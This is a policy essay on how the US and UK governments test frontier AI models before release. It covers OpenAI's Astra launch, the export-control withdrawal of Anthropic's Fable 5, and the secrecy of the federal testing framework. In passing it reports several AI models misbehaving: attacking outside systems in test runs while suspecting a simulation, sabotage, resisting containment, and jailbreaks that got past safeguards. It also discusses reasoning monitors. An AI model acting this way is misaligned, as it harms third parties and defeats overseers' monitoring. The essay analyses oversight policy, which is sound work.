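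OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over "the past several weeks" while it strengthened the protections, but it did not give the original launch date. It attributed the delay to its own assessment of the model and the lessons of the July incident, and did not credit any government tester.

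Under OpenAI's rules, a Critical rating describes what a model could do "with the right tools and access". A model with this rating can still be released, depending on how much risk remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

OpenAI's case included two test results and a new safeguard. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and can stop a task when the model seems to be exceeding its instructions.

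The most important part may be the limit on who gets the dangerous abilities. OpenAI reports that Astra, with its ordinary safeguards, completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that someone could attack through a particular flaw. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, the looser settings for vetted defenders. OpenAI at first gave advanced hacking features only to a small group of testers. In effect, it released the model generally while restricting the ability that had led to the rating. How well this works depends on the safeguards, because both groups use the same underlying model.

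Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had a stricter rule until April 2025, when the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The revised framework allowed it to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI did not rely on this exception for Astra, and Astra might have passed the older test, which applied to the risk left after safeguards. But the older rule set a limit in advance, whereas OpenAI now decides whether it has "sufficiently minimized" a risk when the model is nearly ready to sell.

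UK AISI saw Astra carry out supply-chain attacks in simulations, which complicates the case for release. The institute had given Astra hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model often noted that the setting might be a simulation, so the institute could not tell how far the result would apply to real systems.

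OpenAI published these results in Astra's system card. Elsewhere in the card, it wrote that its alignment evaluations as a whole "make us confident in still deploying this model". It did not explain how it had weighed UK AISI's result against its own. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version for the public, described Astra as better aligned than Sol and left out UK AISI's results.

The institute also did not have time to finish testing whether monitors would catch Astra misbehaving during agent tasks, and it made no claim about how easy the model was to monitor overall. OpenAI released the model although these tests were incomplete.

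The Astra card describes outside jailbreak testing by four private organisations, which found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak, and by SecureBio, a nonprofit that checked the biology safeguards. Unlike the GPT-5.6 card, it has no entry for UK AISI, which had broken the previous model's hacking safeguards in every round. Readers cannot tell from the card whether UK AISI had a chance to attack the new model's safeguards.

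### Models that companies might not release

No company is known to have abandoned a release because of a government test. This is weak evidence that none has, because a company that dropped a model would have little reason to announce it.

In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

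The report describes doubts among staff, but neither company had announced that it would permanently withhold a particular model. The report also does not establish whether government testers had seen the models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, though Anthropic pointed out that this would not make them safe.

### Why it is hard to tell what a test changed

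An outsider who sees only a new launch date cannot tell whether a government test caused the delay. Suppose UK AISI reports a jailbreak to a company on Monday, the company changes a filter on Wednesday, and the launch slips by a week. The report may have caused the delay, but the company's own testers may have found the same jailbreak on Sunday, or the company may have lacked the computing power to serve the customers it expected.

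A test can also influence a company without finding anything. If a company knows that UK AISI will attack a filter, it may strengthen the filter beforehand, leaving the institute with less to report. This influence may be considerable, but counting published findings would miss it, and a company could easily exaggerate it.

Astra's card contains a small example of the difficulty. OpenAI wrote that it had no current plans to offer the model in a mode that skips written reasoning. In its own tests, OpenAI had found that Astra could do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could, which would leave monitors with less to read. UK AISI had found something similar. Either result could have led to the decision, or OpenAI might never have intended to offer the mode.

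To establish what a test changed, someone would need a record the company kept while it was deciding whether to release the model. The table compares such a record with what OpenAI published about Astra around the time of its release.

| Entry in the record | What it would help to establish | What OpenAI published about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Planned launch date and terms, before and after the tests | Whether a finding changed either | Delays to parts of development and release, without the original date |
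| Version tested and version released | Whether the finding applied to the product | A near-final version for Apollo Research; no version stated with UK AISI's results |
| Date the company received each finding | Whether the leaders had it when they decided | No dates for UK AISI's findings |
| The tester's findings and their limits | Whether the company described them fairly | A summary of UK AISI's findings, including limits |
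| The response to each finding, and any retest | Whether a repair followed and worked | A general account of new safeguards, but no specific response beside the supply-chain finding |
| Recommendation, decision and dissent | How the leaders weighed the evidence | The leaders' conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient, informed by an internal report; no account of any disagreement |

Dissent is probably the entry a company would least like to publish, but drug regulators have published it. When the US Food and Drug Administration approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021, it released internal reviews in which its own statisticians disputed the evidence that the drug worked. Readers could see what the objection was and that officials had overruled it. If a member of OpenAI's advisory group thought UK AISI's findings were a reason to wait, nobody outside the company would know.

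Some of the record would have to stay secret, such as the text of a working jailbreak, which attackers could use. The date the company received the jailbreak could be published, since it wouldn't help them.

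## When the US government restricted models in 2026

Companies decide on their own releases, but in June 2026 the US government restricted models from two companies within two weeks. It used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, then asked OpenAI to limit a new model to a few customers. President Trump had just signed an executive order that presented government testing as voluntary.

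### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a testing system. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, and CISA helps defend civilian ones.

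Their first task was to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The testing system covers only hacking, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

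The three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework for companies. A participating company can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30-day period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Many accounts, including Holmberg (2026), *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, mistakenly say that it ends at the public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to some banks on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October. The government's 30 days would start no earlier than 2 August and end on 1 September. Thirty days is also a maximum, so the company would still comply with the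 text if it handed over the model three days before the banks got it.

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected it because he worried it would stifle innovation. The investor David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, reportedly helped persuade him to wait, and dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

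The order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department, acting through the head of NIST, is only one of several offices that the three lead bodies must consult.

Under the order's licensing clause, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models, so officials cannot use the order alone to turn the testing system into a licensing system. But the clause does not forbid licensing under some other law, and the order leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

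### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private firms and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none found a universal jailbreak.

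It is less clear whether the government agreed to the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told officials about the launch several times and that they had not objected. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that another person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved it. Not objecting is much weaker than approving, and both sources were on Anthropic's side.

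*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces what followed to a phone call on Thursday 11 June. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was talking to White House officials about something else when he mentioned that his researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already told Anthropic. The officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios reported that at least five other companies had also called senior officials by Friday morning.

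The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. Officials said they spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model and used export controls only as a last resort. A source familiar with Anthropic said the warning was unexpected. In a call at 1 p.m., the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. A White House official said in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) that officials had shown Amazon's findings to the NSA and felt they had "proof". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model.

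Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement also covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut everyone out.

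Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He gave no details, and Anthropic inferred that the jailbreak had prompted the letter. Reporters found other possible motives. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, describe a loss of trust over Project Glasswing. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. If so, some officials already wanted export controls when Amazon's report gave the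 government an occasion to impose them.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could write it, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

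The government's concern was still reasonable. Anthropic itself had decided the model was too dangerous to sell without safeguards, and the Center for AI Safety pointed out that Fable might be dangerous too if people could easily get past its safeguards. An administration official told Axios that no other model matched Mythos. On this view, a hole in Fable's safeguards matters more than the same hole in a weaker model's, because it gives people access to a more capable model.

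The dispute was partly about whether to judge a jailbreak by what it has produced or by what it might produce next. Anthropic's comparison, which other people can repeat, is good evidence about what the jailbreak has produced but weaker evidence about what it might produce, since a few easy flaws can't show how the technique would do on hard ones. But no one seems to have published evidence that the technique worked on hard flaws.

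Officials had no agreed scale for settling this. Anthropic has since proposed one with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how hard it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's jailbreak would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, since it added little to what existing tools allow.

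### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two authorities Lutnick cited. One is a rule on military intelligence users from certain countries. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second authority before.

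Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But people who use Fable never receive the model. They only get answers to their questions, while the weights stay on a server, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that anyone with enough answers can train an imitation on them, which researchers call distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule doesn't apply to a compiled program, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from one. The rule on military intelligence also doesn't fit Lutnick's order well, since the rule concerns a defined set of countries and the order applied to foreigners from every country.

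Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", while Lawfare found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, but Anthropic complied and negotiated. The legal doubt matters for later cases because the threat of export controls works only as long as companies believe a court would uphold them or don't want to challenge them in court.

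The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the directive the preclearance regime that Trump's order had disclaimed. The directive was close to that in practice, but the order had left the government's legal power to issue it unchanged.

### How access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The next day they met officials at the Commerce Department, and Chris Fall, who then led CAISI, held technical meetings with the company. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse.

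In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official described the next stage. Anthropic wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes. CAISI and the NSA replied that the changes weren't good enough, so Anthropic made more. The heads of various agencies then gradually gave their approval.

Mythos 5 returned first. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the approved list. The letter left the restrictions on Fable unchanged. Mythos 5 is the version with fewer safeguards, but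 officials could approve each of its customers by name, whereas with Fable they had to rely on the filters.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also said that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI had found the first repairs inadequate. CAISI may have thought that the safeguards were strong overall but still had one gap, though both accounts of its view are second-hand.

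The dispute over the model, which the government had already tested, ended with Anthropic also promising to give officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff and computing power, and tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's models went offline. On Wednesday 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model, according to Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. By Thursday the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to offer the model only to partners the government approved. Axios's source explained that GPT-5.6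 had "Mythos-like" capability. The concern was the model's general level of ability and the safeguards it would need, and the source did not cite a particular flaw.

OpenAI agreed, and the preview began on Friday 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return. The company said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company announced a general launch late on Tuesday 7 July, and the launch took place on Thursday 9 July.

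Accounts differ on how the restriction ended. Axios's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted", that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases, and that all the tests and meetings were voluntary.

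The official described the executive order accurately, and OpenAI is not known to have received a letter like Anthropic's. But OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused a request. S&P Global (2026) reported that in mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway. A request is hard to treat as optional when officials talk this way. No company is known to have tested whether it is optional by launching a model against officials' wishes.

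### What part the test results played

Transformer reported that CAISI was "only peripherally involved" in both cases. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but its evaluations apparently had little influence on what happened. According to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle among people the president listened to, including Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

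Kessler, however, told Congress that the letter to Anthropic "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member pressed him, he named CAISI as the part of Commerce that does such assessments. His testimony doesn't establish that a CAISI result led to the letter. Only about a day passed between Jassy's talk with Bessent and the 90-minute deadline, which is enough time to reproduce a jailbreak that someone else has documented, but very little time to find out what else the jailbreak would make the model do.

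Tests seem to have mattered much more when the government was deciding whether to lift a restriction than when it was deciding to impose one. If Axios's official is right, CAISI and the NSA sent Anthropic back to do more work. CAISI also ran its further tests of GPT-5.6 after the request and before the general launch. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a back and forth with the administration, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". In the remarks Axios quoted, he did not link any of the changes to a test result.

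CAISI's staff could judge a repair inadequate, but more senior people decided when the models would be available again. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while another White House official pushed for terms more favorable to industry.

The testing before Fable's launch had mattered even less. It gave officials no reason to object on 9 June but didn't protect Anthropic on 12 June. A company therefore can't cite US government testing as evidence that the government has accepted a release, because officials may change their minds within days over someone else's finding.

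### The removal of Collin Burns

The White House removed Burns in April after he had been in charge of CAISI for only four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, his former employer. Burns would have overseen tests of his former colleagues' models, which was a reason for caution, but he could have stayed out of those tests. Having worked at a rival company evidently didn't disqualify people from working at the centre, since its head of AI safety in July was Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI.

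The removal showed how much CAISI's leaders depend on the White House, which is a particular problem when the White House is fighting one of the companies CAISI tests. In early 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop its limits on military use of its models, and a federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks denied that the export controls were connected to that dispute.

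He may have been right, but Fall, the head of CAISI, was still in a difficult position. If the centre's tests in June had shown that Amazon's jailbreak was trivial, as Anthropic maintained, Fall would have had to tell this to an administration that had removed his predecessor partly because of a connection with Anthropic. The opposite finding would have been much easier to report. There is no evidence that anyone at CAISI changed or held back a result, and its reported demand for more repairs may have been correct. Outsiders had little chance to check, because the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments that same month.

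### The framework since August

On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework was complete. According to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026), the White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about it the next day, and The Information reported that OpenAI and Google were also invited. The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. As of 10 September, the White House had still not published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

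It is also unclear which companies take part. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late August that the NSA has a key role and wants access to "all" models, but that its deputy director did not say which companies had joined. Anthropic and OpenAI probably participate, since Anthropic had promised early access in June and OpenAI had said it was helping officials develop the framework.

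GPT-6 Astra was an early opportunity to use it. The 27 days between OpenAI's warning about the model and its release would fit within a 30-day review. But OpenAI did not attribute the delay to any government tester, and the dates alone don't show that the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model.

Early review had apparently become routine by September, when American officials saw Mythos 5.1 before its release and asked to examine other new models before the British did. Still, the order doesn't require anyone to announce a designation. Google has since released Gemini 4 and Anthropic has released Fable 5.2, but this doesn't show whether the NSA classed either as a covered model or whether officials had objections.

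In June the government imposed a severe consequence without first setting a standard. The framework includes a standard, but it is secret, and a company that fails to meet it faces only the possibility of another letter from Commerce.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, and the agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, and the window is only 30 days. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners", since early access to a model is valuable and companies can't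 currently tell what would qualify them for it.

According to a Financial Times report cited by the Center for AI Safety, the NSA also uses Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. That experience should make its staff good judges of what a model can do. But carrying out attacks also gives the agency reasons to want a powerful model before other people have it, and perhaps to keep quiet about software flaws it finds with one.

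Independent assessors could catch a badly chosen threshold or a wrong designation, but they would not settle what happens if the 30 days run out while the government and a company still disagree about whether a model is safe. The Brennan Center raised this question in June, and the order does not answer it.

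## Who may see and publish the results

The public would learn of a disagreement between officials and a company about a model only if one of them disclosed it. Testers send a finding to the company, share it with other agencies and sometimes publish part of it, and someone can withhold information at each step.

### Who can withhold a finding

The company usually gets the most detail, because its engineers need to reproduce a jailbreak to fix it. But the company isn't entitled to everything. Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA decide when to share the results of the classified hacking tests with developers, so a company could learn that its model was over the threshold without learning why. Testers may also keep their questions private so that the company can't train its next model on them.

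Other agencies may see the finding too. NIST says CAISI works on evaluations with several agencies, including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. Some of them buy AI models, and the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic earlier this year. A company might well care, then, who reads about its model's weaknesses. The published terms don't cover whether it can object to this sharing.

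Testers and companies have four main grounds for keeping a finding from the public. A company can claim that publication would reveal trade secrets, such as how its filters work, and federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime. Either side can object that publishing the details, such as a working jailbreak, would be dangerous. Only the government can classify a finding. The agreement between the company and the government may also restrict publication.

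Some of these grounds for secrecy last longer than others. A jailbreak becomes much less dangerous once the company patches it, and details of a model's design lose most of their commercial value within a few years, but a classified result can stay secret for decades. The agreement is the hardest ground for outsiders to judge because the American announcements gave no rules on confidentiality. Outsiders don't know whether a company can delete a passage from CAISI's report, only comment on it, or block the report altogether.

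No published rule prevents a company from quoting the favourable part of a finding that the tester has to keep quiet about.

### What UK AISI publishes under its own name

UK AISI publishes much more about American models than CAISI does. It has published its own accounts of the Zero Energy attacks, the sabotage tests on Claude models and the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5. It also publishes general results, such as those in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In July 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations, which is some evidence that it doesn't publish only what makes it look good.

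The general results are less useful to someone choosing a model. In its summary of the trends report, the UK government wrote that protection "still varies across companies". A hospital deciding between two suppliers would want to know which companies had weak protection, but that sentence doesn't identify them.

Other British findings seem to have reached the public mainly through the companies' system cards. They include the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found in every round of testing GPT-5.6 and the sevenfold rise in sabotage by Mythos 5. Both findings are unflattering, so companies do publish some bad news. But readers can't compare OpenAI's account of the jailbreaks with the reports that UK AISI sent the company.

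Readers can compare OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks with UK AISI's, because UK AISI also published the results itself. It published them weeks after the release, too late for anyone deciding whether to adopt the model on its first day, but early enough to expose any misleading summary. Its account also kept the finding easy to find, although OpenAI's short public overview of Astra had left it out.

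### The halt to CAISI's reports

The American government became more secretive in stages. In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down its web section on the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. As far as anyone knows, the agreements continued. Trade outlets that reprinted the announcement still carry it, but the department no longer publishes an official text that someone could hold the companies to.

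On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the report, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The instruction came amid growing worry that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials also thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the pause may have been partly about who would be in charge. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

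Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's role and asked only that the government let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". An official could read that as a request for more reports on Chinese models. CAISI later produced more of them, though there is no sign that the letter prompted them.

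A pause for putting an order into effect should presumably end once officials have done so, and the framework was complete by early August. Yet in November the Associated Press report carried by ABC News still described the centre as having "stopped publishing its research". That description is too broad, because by early December NIST listed five relevant items from after the June instruction. Two are guidance, one on preparing for incidents during training and testing and the other a draft on measuring how much a model helps people do harmful things. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on that draft until February 2027. The draft could help outsiders judge an uplift study of an American model if CAISI published one.

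The other three items are about the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, and Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI. None of the five is a report on an unreleased American model, and there is no sign that CAISI has published one elsewhere since June.

It is less clear how much the instruction changed. The last full report on NIST's list that covers pre-release testing of an American model seems to be the December 2024 report on OpenAI's o1. CAISI had published few of its evaluations even before June, so the instruction probably mainly removed the prospect of more such reports.

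### What CAISI can publish when it is allowed to

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it nine days later. The 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) identifies the compressed version of the model that CAISI tested and the chips it ran on, and gives margins of error for the scores. To check its set-up, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's own tests and got matching results. It disclosed less about biology. It explained that its private question set measured whether the model complied and in how much detail, but printed none of the questions.

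The assessment also includes results for American models, for comparison. On a test of writing attacks on known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Claude Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. The companies had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models for this test. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so the assessment is the closest thing since June to a CAISI report on an unreleased American model. But it came three months after Mythos Preview was announced and had no bearing on whether Anthropic should release the model.

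CAISI (2026) and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks in the tests. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In the 41 browser tasks, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the target, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

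Defenders therefore learned that a model able to take over a small, weakly defended network would soon be free to download. The text doesn't name the American models included in the averages.

Publication also lets outsiders notice inconsistencies. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the browser test in CAISI's assessment of that model and 24% in its assessment of Kimi K3, published six days later. The difference is small and may come from how the testers ran the model, but outsiders can ask about it only because CAISI published both scores.

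### The unpublished framework

The government has been even more secretive about the voluntary framework it completed in August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will get the details. That leaves the rest of the industry and allied governments to guess which models are covered and where the thresholds are. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still evolving.

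Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted part of the security argument. There might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, he said, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". In September a coalition of more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) explains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had previewed the document to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that this entrenches the largest developers, because a start-up can't prepare for a review whose terms it has never seen.

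Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often challenges the use of presidential power, requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the agencies to release whatever parts they could separate from the secret ones and to explain anything they withheld. The group sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of the records was "measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the review.

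By mid-September the government had released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest redacted. He learned little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. That month the two sides reached an agreement, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

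The government issued its refusal on 30 October, with an index of the records it was withholding. The table summarises the index's contents, as described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

| Records withheld | Pages | Dates | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber-security information; privilege for internal deliberation and legal advice |
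| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | The same privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The government said it could not release any part of these 60 pages. No court is known to have ruled on whether it was right.

Even so, the index indicates that officials had treated at least one model as covered, because the 28 messages named partners who could have "a covered model" before its release. The earliest message dates from 25 June, more than a month before the framework was finished, so officials were apparently running part of the system before they had finished writing its rules. By that day the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

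Congress has not passed a law setting up the review, but there is an executive order. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) overlooks that order when it claims that the process has no legal authority of any kind. The government identified the draft order from May as the record covering its legal authority. It withheld that draft too, so outsiders can't assess its reasoning.

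### Security and the cost of secrecy

There are strong reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Someone who saw the NSA's hacking tests might work out which attacks the agency considers feasible, and a company that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to learn which organisations had early access to a powerful model.

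None of this explains why the government must hide how a company joins, who hears its objections or what happens when the review period ends. The argument that the document is still evolving is even weaker, because NIST published its uplift guidance as a draft so that people could comment on it.

The main drawback of secrecy is that a company can cite a test whose content outsiders can't check. When Fable returned in July, Anthropic and a US official gave conflicting accounts of what CAISI had thought of the repairs. CAISI could probably have cleared this up in a paragraph, but it has published nothing on the subject. Customers had only the word of Anthropic, which was selling the product, and of an anonymous official who had helped take it off the market.

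### A short public notice

The government could keep the dangerous material secret and still publish a short notice for each model it tests. The notice would give the version tested, the dates, the access the testers had, an outline of their methods and their conclusion. It would also record whether anyone had removed anything, and on what grounds. CAISI already publishes most of this about Chinese models. The table compares its assessment of GLM-5.2 with what is public about the tests it ran on GPT-5.6 that summer.

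| Item | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | A compressed version of the public weights | Not public |
| Dates | Finished 8 July, published 17 July | Late June to early July, according to press accounts |
| Access | The weights, on servers that CAISI controlled | Not public |
| Methods | Named tests, settings and margins of error | Not public |
| Conclusion | Similar overall to a leading American model from six months earlier; mixed safeguards | Nothing from CAISI; Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" |
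| Material left out | The contents of private tests, including the biology questions | Unknown |

GLM-5.2 was easier to report on because its weights were public and CAISI had no agreement with Z.ai to protect. But in the same assessment, CAISI explained how it accessed the American models and which of their safeguards were off, so it can describe its access to a closed model without revealing the company's secrets.

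A notice could still help attackers if it revealed a weak filter before the company had fixed it. Software researchers have long given the maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. Testers could do the same with the details of a jailbreak and still publish the rest of the notice on the day of the release.

The more serious worry is that companies will stop sharing models if they expect embarrassing results to be published. The British experience is mildly reassuring. UK AISI published its finding about Astra's supply-chain attacks in September, and in November OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, but nobody has linked that to anything the institute published.

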